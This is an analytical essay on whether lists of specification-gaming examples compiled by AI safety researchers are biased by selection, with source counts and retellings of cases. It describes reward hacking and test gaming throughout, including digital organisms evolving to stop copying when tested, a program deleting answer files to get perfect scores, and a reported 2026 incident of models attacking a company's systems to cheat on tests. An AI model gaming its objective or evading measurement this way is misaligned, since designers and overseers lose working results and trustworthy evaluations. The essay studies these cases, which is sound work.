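# Do AI Safety Researchers' Lists of Specification Gaming Examples Bring Back the Bias That Neutral Sources Avoided?

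## Specification gaming, the lists of examples and the dispute about them

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), a post by Krakovna, Uesato and seven colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory. They compare it to a student who gets marks by copying someone else's homework but doesn't learn the material.

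People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe cite cases of specification gaming as small, real instances of a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal. Many of the early cases came from researchers who were indifferent to that argument, which seems like a reason to trust them. But most people learned of the cases through lists, and AI safety researchers compiled several of those lists, including the best known. By choosing which cases to include, they may have introduced a bias that the original researchers didn't have.

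Nearly all the early cases involve one of two techniques. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, in return. Training makes the actions that bring higher rewards more frequent. The formula that produces the number is called the reward function, and it defines the agent's whole task. Krakovna and colleagues take their lead example from a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues. The task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

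An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions using a formula called the fitness function, keeps the best, copies them with random changes and repeats the process. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this method to horse breeding in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Unlike a breeder, who looks at the horse, the algorithm selects candidates only by their scores.

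Reward hacking is the narrower term, for specification gaming by a system that trains on a reward or receives a score, but recent papers often use it for all specification gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, even applies the term to medical image models that involved no reinforcement learning. These models were supposed to detect pneumonia but instead identified scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases. The survey also shows how much specification gaming has changed since the Lego block example. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

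Krakovna and colleagues place specification gaming on a spectrum with welcome surprises such as Move 37, the pivotal play by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The flipped block is a failure only because the designer wanted a stack. Anyone who calls a case gaming therefore has to judge what the designer intended, even before any question of bias comes up.

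### Karl Sims's falling creatures

Karl Sims, who worked in computer animation, published his virtual creatures in 1994, and they are among the older cases on the lists. Each creature had a body of jointed rigid blocks and a small neural network that turned signals from its sensors into forces at the joints. The evolutionary algorithm varied the body and the network together, so a creature's height could change as well as its gait. A population was typically 300, the top fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

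According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims measured the land creatures' fitness by their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the algorithm produced tall, stiff towers that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them a bit further.

A rough calculation shows why falling over scored well. If a rigid tower of height *h* topples about its base, its centre of mass ends up about *h*/2 to one side. Over ten seconds, that averages *h*/20 per second without moving a joint, and doubling the height doubles the score. Legs score very little until several blocks and the network that drives them all work together, so a search that keeps whatever currently scores best is likely to find the tower first.

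Sims fixed this by letting the creatures fall before measuring their speed. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Height alone no longer raised a creature's score, and the algorithm went on to produce creatures that crawled, hopped and inched along.

In the tower case, the simulated physics and the algorithm worked correctly, but the fitness function rewarded moving fast rather than walking. Some of Sims's swimmers, by contrast, exploited a flaw in the simulator. They twitched small body parts very quickly, which made numerical errors accumulate and gave them free energy to speed through the water. Lehman and colleagues classify the towers under misspecified fitness functions and the swimmers under "unintended debugging". Krakovna and colleagues count exploits of simulator bugs as specification gaming too, because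 the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulator was sound.

### Who compiled the lists

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a short list, *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, in 2015 with the stated aim of prompting thought about how AIs could misbehave. In one example, a program paused Tetris to avoid losing. In another, a simulated cyclist received rewards for progress towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in tiny circles near the start. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated.

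Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, traced the often-repeated story of a military neural network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern concluded that this probably never happened and gathered real cases for people to cite instead. The essay is dated 2011 in Gwern's index, but Gwern kept adding to the list, which includes work from 2019.

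Four lists then appeared between February and April 2018. One was *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run consequences of AI. AI Impacts included successful surprises as well as misspecified goals, and warned that the list was highly incomplete.

Alex Irpan, then at Google Brain, included several cases in a long essay on why deep reinforcement learning often disappoints. Some came from published papers and others from colleagues. In one, an agent being trained to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds, because that ended the episode with zero reward, while staying in bounds usually lost it points. Irpan (2018) admits that the colleagues' stories are second-hand and unsupported by video, but finds none of them implausible.

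Lehman and colleagues collected their examples by writing to the mailing lists of their own field, digital evolution, and published 32 anecdotes out of 90 submissions. Researchers had been telling each other these stories at conferences for years, and Lehman and colleagues wanted to publish first-hand versions before they were lost or garbled. Only some of the anecdotes are about specification gaming. The rest describe results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations or resembled something in nature.

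In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) combined the scattered collections into one public spreadsheet, the master list, on 2 April 2018. It started with 30 examples and a form for anyone to submit more, and by April 2020 it held around 60. Krakovna thanked Gwern, Irpan and Catherine Olsson. Simonite (2018) reported in *Wired* that Olsson, a researcher at Google, kept a private collection of AI bugs.

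Krakovna and Armstrong worked on AI safety, and AI Impacts studies AI risk among other things. Gwern is an independent writer who has argued about AI risk in many essays. Irpan was a robotics and reinforcement learning researcher with no safety role when he wrote his list, though he changed fields six years later (Irpan, 2024). Lehman and most of his co-authors came from evolutionary computation and artificial life, and they most wanted to persuade biologists who dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation". They mention AI safety in their discussion as one of several fields where the stories might be useful.

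The phrase "AI safety researchers' lists" is only partly accurate. Krakovna, a safety researcher, keeps the master list for a safety purpose and made the final decision on what fitted the definition. But collectors outside the field had already gathered much of the material.

The falling creatures show how widely an example can spread by this route. In 1994 Sims wrote one dry sentence about the problem, which Gwern's list quotes: it "can be necessary to prevent creatures from generating high velocities by simply falling over". A reader commenting under Armstrong's post added, from memory, that the winners had grown very tall. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, published the full version, with towers and somersaults, 24 years after the event. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, on Sims's website, includes a blooper reel showing "unexpected methods of cheating". In the thread *A.I. gone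 wrong*, on a programmers' humour forum, the case is shortened to one of a string of one-liners.

### The dispute

The argument over these examples has three moves, and only the first has clear authors.

The dispute begins with a critique of where talk about all-powerful AI comes from. In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement behind it uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

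They criticise the project of building such a system and want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. They do not set out to explain away the Lego block. Saying that fear of AI catastrophe is a product of this ideology, and deserves little credence for that reason, is a further step. That step is contestable, because a belief's origin only sometimes counts against it. It is still an easy step to take, and the other two moves make sense only as responses to it.

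The reply to Gebru and Torres is that people outside the ideology documented the failures. Sims was trying to get block creatures to walk, more than two decades before the word "longtermism" existed. This reply is reconstructed from remarks that are older than Gebru and Torres's acronym. Irpan came close to making it in February 2018. He was sick of stories about paperclip optimisers, the hypothetical superintelligence that wrecks the world to make paperclips, and saw no reason to speculate that far "when present-day examples happen all the time". Armstrong also came close in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, where he introduced the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues by stressing that current agents already did these things and that nobody was theorising about a future superintelligence.

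The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failures are made up. It is weaker as a general claim about sources, because some famous cases came from people concerned with safety. The best-known video shows a boat in the game CoastRunners circling to hit targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI published it in 2016 as a lesson about designing safe AI systems.

The rejoinder is that insiders chose which failures everyone else hears about. This argument is also a reconstruction. The closest thing in print is a University of Oxford project page, *When AI Goes Bad*. It points out that codes of ethics and laws develop in response to past failings, so it matters a great deal which events people class as failings and how they present them. The page is about policy in general and does not mention the safety lists.

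The rejoinder shifts the doubt from the people who report examples to the people who collect them. Someone making it can accept that Sims told the truth, and that all of the master list's sixty or so entries are accurate, and still hold that the collection gives a false picture of how AI systems usually go wrong. There is some support for this within machine learning. In the same essay that complains about paperclip stories, Irpan calls reward hacking "the exception" and says that agents much more often settle into a mediocre habit and never get out of it, like the simulated cheetah that ended up moving along on its back. Krakovna's definition deliberately excludes such cases, because the master list is for clear hacks, not for solutions that are merely poor. Any collector of gaming cases would have drawn the line in much the same place, whether or not they feared AI. But someone who knows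 AI failures only from the list will have seen many ingenious cheats and hardly any of the mediocre solutions that Irpan ran into far more often.

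## What it means for a source to have no stake

Someone who defends the examples by pointing out that neutral people reported them could mean that the behaviour happened as described, that the experimenter didn't set up the task to make a system cheat and so prove a point, or that the case is typical of what happens when people train such systems. A source's lack of interest in AI risk supports these three claims to very different degrees, and someone who collects the examples can weaken some of the claims but not others.

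### Staging, accuracy and typicality

A source's neutrality is most valuable as evidence that an example wasn't staged. Charles Ofria's experiment, which Lehman and colleagues retell, shows why. Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. Organisms that performed computational tasks ran and copied themselves faster, and to exclude that effect, Ofria had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent.

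Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

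A safety researcher today might build almost the same apparatus to find out whether a system can learn to hide an ability from a test. Ofria built it to hold a number constant, and the evasion interfered with his experiment. William Punch had a similar problem when he used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists on the project patched their energy model, but the algorithm found another flaw in it. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so Punch probably didn't stage the result.

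A collector cannot remove this assurance. Using the story in 2018 could not change why the organisms had stopped copying in a study from 2001. A collector could fill a list with staged cases, but whether a case is staged depends on how it arose. The one exception is that a popular list with a submission form might tempt people to produce cases for it. There is no sign that anyone did, and the temptation could only affect experiments run after the master list appeared in April 2018.

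A person with no view on AI risk has no reason to exaggerate it, but can still be careless, misremember or joke. Retelling then adds more errors. Retellings of Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 simulated cyclist can be checked against the original wording, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university lecture slides. In the original, the cyclist rides in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Armstrong's 2015 list the circles are tiny, and in the master list the cyclist circles the goal instead of the start.

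Neither mistake concerns the reward, so the lesson still holds. The Lego block example has a more serious error because it misdescribes the reward itself. In reply to a reader, Krakovna and colleagues conceded that their 2020 post made the reward sound proportional to the height of the block's bottom face. The agent actually got a fixed bonus for grasping the block with that face more than 3 centimetres up. This makes the flip less exotic, since it was simply the easiest way to get the bonus. The master list correctly described the reward as depending on a threshold. So collectors can introduce errors into the version most people read, but the original reports survive, and anyone who follows the links can correct those errors.

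A source's neutrality is least useful for showing that its examples are typical. Sims mentioned the falling creatures because they were a nuisance he had to design around, and he did not say how often such things happen. Typicality is also a property of a collection rather than a single report, so a collector can change it by choosing which reports to include.

Seventeen entries on Krakovna's master list retell incidents that Lehman and colleagues also describe in their paper, and sixteen of those come from the paper's two categories about badly specified fitness functions and exploited bugs. The master list omits the simulated robot that walked on its elbows when the task was to keep its feet off the ground, and the digital organism that evolved a step counter and so stopped exactly at the end of a trail it couldn't sense. Those stories come from the same community and are just as true.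 Krakovna had a good reason to leave them out, since they aren't specification gaming, but the field's systems will seem much worse behaved to anyone who moves from the paper to the master list, even though the facts are the same.

In the seventeenth incident, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on components that weren't connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues put this among the legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected. It appears on the master list as a case of gaming. Both classifications have some merit, since the circuit did distinguish the signals, but a designer would presumably want it to work in a warmer room too. Thompson's neutrality doesn't settle the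 disagreement, which is about what he wanted rather than what he saw.

### Counting the master list

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the master list from April 2024, can be used to count how many of the sources were neutral. It has 62 entries, with columns for the original authors, the original source and the person credited with finding the case.

The count below treats an entry as coming from safety researchers if the original work was itself AI safety research, or if the people who published it presented the case as a lesson about safety. Eight entries qualify:

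- the boat race that OpenAI published in 2016
- two cases from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences: a Pong player that fooled its reward predictor by bouncing the ball back and forth, and a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object because it had moved between the object and the camera
- three Atari cases from a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents exploited faults in a learned model of the reward
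- a Road Runner agent, from a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues on safe reinforcement learning, that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2
- a text generator, from a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, that produced obscene text after a coding error reversed the sign of its reward

| Date on the list | Entries | From safety researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 22 | 0 |
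| 2014–2015 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016–2019 | 34 | 8 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| No date | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 8 |

The year 2014 is a convenient dividing line because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the risk argument to a wide audience that year. The line isn't perfect, because some people had worried about the risk for decades. Still, none of the 22 older entries comes from safety research, while nearly a quarter of those from 2016 to 2019 do. Only one entry is later than 2019, so the list can support the claim about neutral sources at most for the period before language models came to dominate the subject.

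The dates are publication dates, and some of the events happened earlier. An entry dated 2018 describes a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player opened with moves extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include those moves, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game. Dating entries by event instead would raise the number of older entries to at least 23.

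A stricter rule could add three more entries that link to OpenAI's blog, because the company has talked about safety since its foundation. That would bring the total to 11. Adding two robotics papers from DeepMind, including the one on the Lego block, and two borderline cases discussed in the next part would make it 15, just under a quarter of the list. Counting pieces of work instead of entries lowers the share. Several sources supply two or three entries each, so the 62 entries come from about 52 pieces of work, five of which are safety research. Under any of these rules, most of the material came from outside safety research.

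A safety paper can also report a failure that nobody staged, so an author's stake is a reason to check for staging but isn't evidence of it. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally produced an obscene text generator when one of their code edits flipped the sign of the reward. The same edit flipped a second term that normally keeps the text close to ordinary language. With only the first error, the output would probably have been gibberish.

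The column that credits finders looks less neutral. Lehman and colleagues get full or shared credit for 12 entries and Gwern for 10. Safety researchers get it for at least 12: Jan Leike for five, Rohin Shah for three, Armstrong for two, and Ramana Kumar and Matthew Rahtz for one each. Leike, Kumar and Rahtz also co-wrote the 2020 post with Krakovna and others. Four of Leike's five finds come from papers Leike helped write, but the other eight of the 12 started outside safety research. Another eight entries name no finder. If Krakovna found those, which is only a guess, safety researchers found 20 of the 62 entries, about a third.

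Safety researchers produced about 13% of the entries and found somewhere between a fifth and a third of them, and one safety researcher, Krakovna, had the final decision on all of them. These facts are roughly what the rejoinder about insiders needs, though they don't yet show whether anyone misused that position. Later retellings can leave out the outsiders altogether. Rogero introduces the early examples as "chronicled by researchers at DeepMind", which is accurate about who chronicled them, and two of the three examples that follow are among the eight.

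### Borderline sources

People who changed their minds, or who had a stake in something else, are hard to classify as having a stake or not.

The master list cites *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) for the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball. Stuart Russell later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI risk, notably in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. It is unclear whether his later warnings make the robot an insider's example.

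The paper's purpose suggests not. It is about reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn too slowly. Klassen's slides illustrate the difficulty with a small version of the cyclist problem, in which each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. With no time limit, the cyclist can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

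Ng and colleagues proved that one form of bonus never causes this. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent a bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* of

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now costs 4, because the agent has to repay the bonus. Going forward and back loses 2 points. Around any closed loop the bonuses cancel, so riding in circles can never pay because of them, and whatever behaviour was best under the original reward remains best.

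In 1999, Ng and colleagues were explaining what their abstract calls "well-known" bugs and offering a fix. If they had any stake in how bad the bugs looked, it was in showing that good theory could get rid of them. The fix covers only errors that the bonus introduces, not errors in the original reward. Russell had some interest in the larger question even then, since the 1995 textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig discusses what would happen if AI succeeded. But only the interests people had at the time of an experiment matter to whether it was staged, and Russell's later views couldn't have affected a soccer robot from the 1990s.

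Peter Vamplew is a harder case, because he both wrote a source paper and contributed to the list. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) asked whether a toy robotics kit was suitable for teaching the subject. The robot ran a standard learning algorithm on board and had two tasks, with differing results. According to the master list, one robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and received a reward for staying on a track. It had no reverse action, but by alternating left and right turns it learned to back along a straight section instead of following the track round a curve.

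The list credits Vamplew with finding this case. He also helped write some of the list's descriptions, and by then he was publishing on how to align AI with human values. In 2004 his stake was in whether the kit worked in a classroom, but as a contributor he had a different stake, which could have influenced which of his old results he thought worth sending in. His involvement probably made the entry more accurate, though, since he knew what the robot had done. The list also credits Jesús Higueras and David Ha with finding their own cases. When the finder is also the source, the case goes through one less retelling in which details could be lost.

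Researchers in evolutionary computation had no stake in AI risk, but they had a considerable one in a related claim. Lehman and colleagues wanted to show that evolution inside a computer is creative, and they offered co-authorship to everyone whose anecdote they chose. They describe their collection as "fact-checked", but the people who could check the stories were mostly the people telling them. Having experimenters check their own stories helps prevent the errors a stranger might introduce, but it does less to correct for an experimenter's fondness for a good story. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the surprise itself is subjective and that there is only the experimenter's word for it.

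This other stake pushes in the same direction as the one critics suspect in safety researchers, because a story about an algorithm outwitting its maker can promote evolution as well as warn about AI. For example, GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one set of experiments, its fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, one candidate deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so that candidate and all its peers scored perfectly. Lehman and colleagues call this and similar incidents evolution's "creative mischief". It would be equally accurate, though duller, to say that a random edit deleted some files and a badly written test gave every candidate full marks.

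None of this makes the GenProg report false, and nobody staged the incident to frighten the public. But many of the sources cared how clever the machine looked, so "no stake" has to mean only that they had no stake in whether AI is dangerous.

### Neutral sources with weak evidence

Some of the sources on the master list with the least stake are also the least reliable. Five entries rest on neither a technical publication nor a recording that anyone could check.

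The Roomba is the best-known example. A Twitter user, Custard Smingleigh, described connecting a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner and rewarding it for speed and for not triggering its bumper sensors. Smingleigh wrote that it "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back." The tweet reached the list through a Tumblr blog, and the entry has no video, code or date. The story may well be true, but it is told like a joke, and Smingleigh had every reason to tell it well.

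Another entry concerns a genetic algorithm for classifying images that supposedly inferred the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive, which affected how long they took to load. The source is a 2013 comment on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion of an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.

Two more entries are about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat from the early 1980s designed to discover useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Both link to the same 1984 magazine profile, although the list names Lenat as the author of one of them. In the first, a "game-playing agent" earns points by falsely inserting its name as the author of valuable items. In the Wikipedia article *Reward hacking*, a single heuristic, H59, reached the highest possible rating by taking credit for what other heuristics had achieved. The programmers stopped this by moving part of the code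 to a protected section that heuristics couldn't modify. Both accounts describe a false claim of credit, but they disagree about what made it, and it is much easier to imagine a game-playing agent as a cheat than one rule among many inside a larger program.

The weakest of the five comes from the video game website Kotaku, which reported in 2016 that computer-controlled ships in *Elite Dangerous* had begun to use impossibly powerful weapons. The headline ended "Skynet is Here". According to the explanation quoted in the entry, a networking problem apparently let the ships combine the properties of different weapons. The entry mentions no objective for the ships, so it's hard to see what specification they gamed. Although Kotaku had no position to defend on existential risk, it had an incentive to attract readers.

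All five come from people outside AI safety. The eight entries from safety researchers all lead to a paper or to a laboratory's own account, and six of them link to a video or image of the behaviour. Only four of the 22 entries from before 2014 do. Much of that difference is due to age, since researchers weren't posting clips online in 1994. Still, a sceptic checking whether a behaviour really occurred would often do better with the sources that have a stake than with the neutral ones.

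Some entries in the list include caveats. The one about an agent that made a key reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, has a note saying this may be an intended feature and not a bug. A stronger entry can also support a weak one. Vamplew's robot reversed along its track 14 years before the tweet about the Roomba, under a reward that also failed to penalise going backwards, so at least one learning robot has done what the Roomba story describes. Readers who would rather not rely on such support can delete all five entries. That leaves 57, of which 49 come from outside safety research and 19 are from before 2014.

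## How examples are selected before and after they reach a list

Before a case can appear on the master list, several people in turn have to decide that it is worth passing on. The chain can be long, as it was for the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball. David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training the robot, told Stuart Russell about it, and Russell, Ng and Harada used the story in their 1999 paper on reward shaping. Armstrong repeated it in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, where he named the trainers and noted that Russell had heard it in a personal communication. Gwern also listed it, and Krakovna credits Gwern with finding it. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the April 2024 copy of the master list, the authors' column reads "Ng et al, 1999" and omits Andre and Teller. A reader would naturally assume that Ng and colleagues trained the robot, when their account was already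 second-hand.

Any of these people could have dropped the story. People presumably did drop most stories of this kind, for reasons that differed from step to step.

### What experimenters notice

An exploit has to look odd to someone before it can reach a list, and often the first sign is a score that is too good. Lehman and colleagues collected an anecdote from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspect the simulator. An enormous braking force overflowed the calculation and sometimes registered as zero, which the fitness function treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

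Peter Krcah had a similar experience with simulated creatures that were supposed to jump. He scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some very tall creatures scored almost ten times higher than earlier ones. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted as it fell, which raised the foot high in the air without a jump.

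Neither of them would have had much reason to look if the cheat had raised the score by only 5%. Somebody also has to know enough to recognise the failure. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was standard in geology, and the solutions scored so well that the experimenters were delighted. But an expert saw that the solutions were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. Without the expert, the experiment might have been reported as a success.

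So the first filter, which experimenters apply without meaning to, removes cheats that are too small to stand out or that nobody present is qualified to spot. This makes the lists shorter than they should be. It may also remove the cases that matter most in practice, since an exploit that looks like good work is more likely to end up in use than a creature that falls over.

Some results that look like exploits turn out to be correct solutions. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a standard problem, learning which of several input signals to pass on, and got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters assumed that the system had found an exploit, but there was no way to tell until they ran a solution on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug. The solution passed every case, and it needed so few rules because it also used the order in which the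 logic engine evaluated them.

### What they tell other people

A researcher who finds an exploit usually fixes it and moves on. Lehman and colleagues give two reasons why few of these incidents were published. The exploit had generally kept researchers from answering their research question, so they considered it a nuisance, and surprise is subjective, which makes it awkward to report in a scientific paper. Researchers instead shared the stories by word of mouth, for laughs in their groups and comic relief in talks.

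When researchers tell stories for comic relief, they favour those in which the machine does something absurd and the experimenter looks a little foolish. A slightly wrong reward that produces a slightly worse walk isn't funny, so people are unlikely to mention it at a conference. Stories told as jokes also tend to leave out how many runs there were, how often the exploit appeared, and how easily the experimenter got rid of it.

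The master list's entry on Krcah's creatures leaves out the ones that jumped as he wanted. In his first experiment, he scored creatures by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. The usual result was a creature about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. He only occasionally got a tall tower that scored well by standing still. In a second experiment with a different measure, "some" creatures somersaulted. The entry covers only this experiment, and it describes "the creatures", not just some of them, as developing a pole and flipping over instead of jumping.

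Word of mouth can also produce a story about something that never happened. In the versions of the tank legend that Gwern collected, the network learned to recognise cloudy weather, the angle of the morning shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. Gwern suspects that the legend began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Another story that Gwern examined concerns a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had trained that network badly on purpose, to find out whether people could detect the fault, but a 2017 retelling leaves out this fact, which an honest list would need, and presents the failure as a genuine mistake.

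Gwern, a collector of such examples, looked for the source of the popular tank story because it would have made a useful cautionary example for AI safety and because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had cited it. After failing to find a source, Gwern advised people to stop telling the story, even though it supported a wider worry that Gwern thought was justified.

### Lehman and colleagues' call for anecdotes

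The first large collection of digital evolution examples came from inside the field. Lehman and colleagues received about 90 stories through the field's mailing lists. The three organising lead authors, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, then picked what the paper calls a "greatest hits" collection. The first version had 27 anecdotes and the final one had 32, a little over a third of the submissions. The rejected stories remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare them with the chosen ones.

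The call could only collect stories from people who were still in touch with the field and still remembered them. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that many other stories have been lost as researchers retired. The call also asked for surprises, so researchers whose algorithms had worked as planned had nothing to send.

The organisers sorted the chosen anecdotes into four categories:

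- **Misspecified fitness functions**, where the score rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. When GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order.
- **Unintended debugging**, where evolution exploited an unknown flaw in a simulator or a piece of hardware. Robots in the video game NERO developed a wiggle that let them walk up walls they were supposed to go around.
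- **Exceeded expectations**, where the solution was legitimate but the experimenter hadn't thought of it or had thought it impossible. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer couldn't invent even a table. His system evolved several, and one of them has been in use for nearly two decades.
- **Convergence with biology**, where the results resembled something in nature. Tom Ray expected to tinker for years with Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened. Parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing, followed by parasites of the parasites.

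The paper gives no totals for the categories, but the final version has five, six, eight and eight titled stories in them, or 27 in all. Some titles cover more than one project, and counting those projects separately brings each category to about eight. On either count, at least half of the stories are about results that were better than expected or resembled biology.

This balance probably doesn't reflect how often each kind of surprise happens. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between intended and actual selection is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people, yet it is their smallest category when counted by titles. The most likely explanation is that they chose a range of examples to show biologists how varied and lifelike digital evolution is. If so, the neutral collection understates gaming as a share of all surprises and can't serve as an unbiased standard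 for judging the master list.

### How a case gets onto the master list

The first 30 entries came from existing collections, so other people had already selected them. In a later review, when 20 submissions had brought the total to 50, Krakovna credited the earlier collectors and the people who submitted cases through the public form with the hard work of finding and summarising cases. Krakovna put the entries into a common format, clarified or shortened some of the summaries, and checked whether each case fitted the definition of specification gaming or was merely surprising.

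All of this took about ten hours, including setting up the spreadsheet, or about 12 minutes per entry. That is enough time to read a summary, shorten it and decide whether it belongs, but not enough to contact an experimenter or find out how many runs behaved normally, and Krakovna doesn't claim to have done either. Krakovna checked what kind of case each entry was, and mostly relied on the original reports and whoever had found them for the facts.

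The form also changed who looked for examples. As the list became popular, it attracted more submissions, presumably from people who had read it. Four entries in the 2024 copy credit an anonymous submission. One is about a home-made version of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever. Another describes a simulated world in which giving birth took no energy, so one species took to eating its own children. A reader who enjoyed the falling creatures can easily recognise these as suitable, and is less likely to think of submitting a dull case. The early storytellers' tastes can therefore shape what is submitted by people who never met them.

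Entries can also disappear from the list. *A.I. gone wrong* and the November 2018 blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* both reproduce samples from the list that include a skin lesion classifier, which had learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. The 2024 copy omits this entry without explanation. One possible reason is that the fault lay in the photographs, not the objective. But the copy still includes networks that were supposed to learn which mushrooms were poisonous and instead relied on the fact that edible and poisonous ones always alternated. The two mistakes are so similar that it's hard to see why a strict application of the definition would remove only one.

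The list has barely grown since 2020, so Krakovna's admission rule has had very little effect on which newer cases people know about.

### What the master list took from the paper

Fourteen entries on the master list name Lehman and colleagues' paper as the finder or the original source. The table compares where those entries came from with the make-up of the paper.

| Category in the paper | Titled stories | Entries on the master list |
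|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | 7 |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | 7 |
| Exceeded expectations | 8 | 0 |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 |

A category can have more entries than titles because one title may cover several incidents. Sims's falling creatures and Krcah's pole-vaulters, for example, share a title. The line between the first two categories is also a little uncertain. The first version of the paper put the superimposed carbon atoms under bugs, and the final version moved them to misspecified fitness functions. Keeping them under bugs would make the split six and eight, and the two zeros would not change.

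Krakovna therefore took none of the stories that the paper treats as welcome surprises or parallels with nature. The only such story on the list, Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit, came from Irpan's essay instead. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* lists the same circuit as "Goldilocks Electronics", among programs that cheat or misbehave.

Krakovna's definition admits only clear hacks, which is enough to explain the zeros. Bentley asked for a table that stands up, so getting one doesn't qualify as a hack.

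Some of the omissions are hard to explain as an attempt to frighten people. The list leaves out two of the paper's stories about small robots that learned to find food and avoid poison, and could signal to one another with a blue light. In one, after some robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to flash blue at the poison. In the other, robots lit up on finding food but then drove behind it, which hid the light from their rivals. Machines that deceive each other are much closer to what people fear from advanced AI than a tower that falls over. But the robots were competing, and deception was a legitimate way to compete, so there was no specification for them to game.

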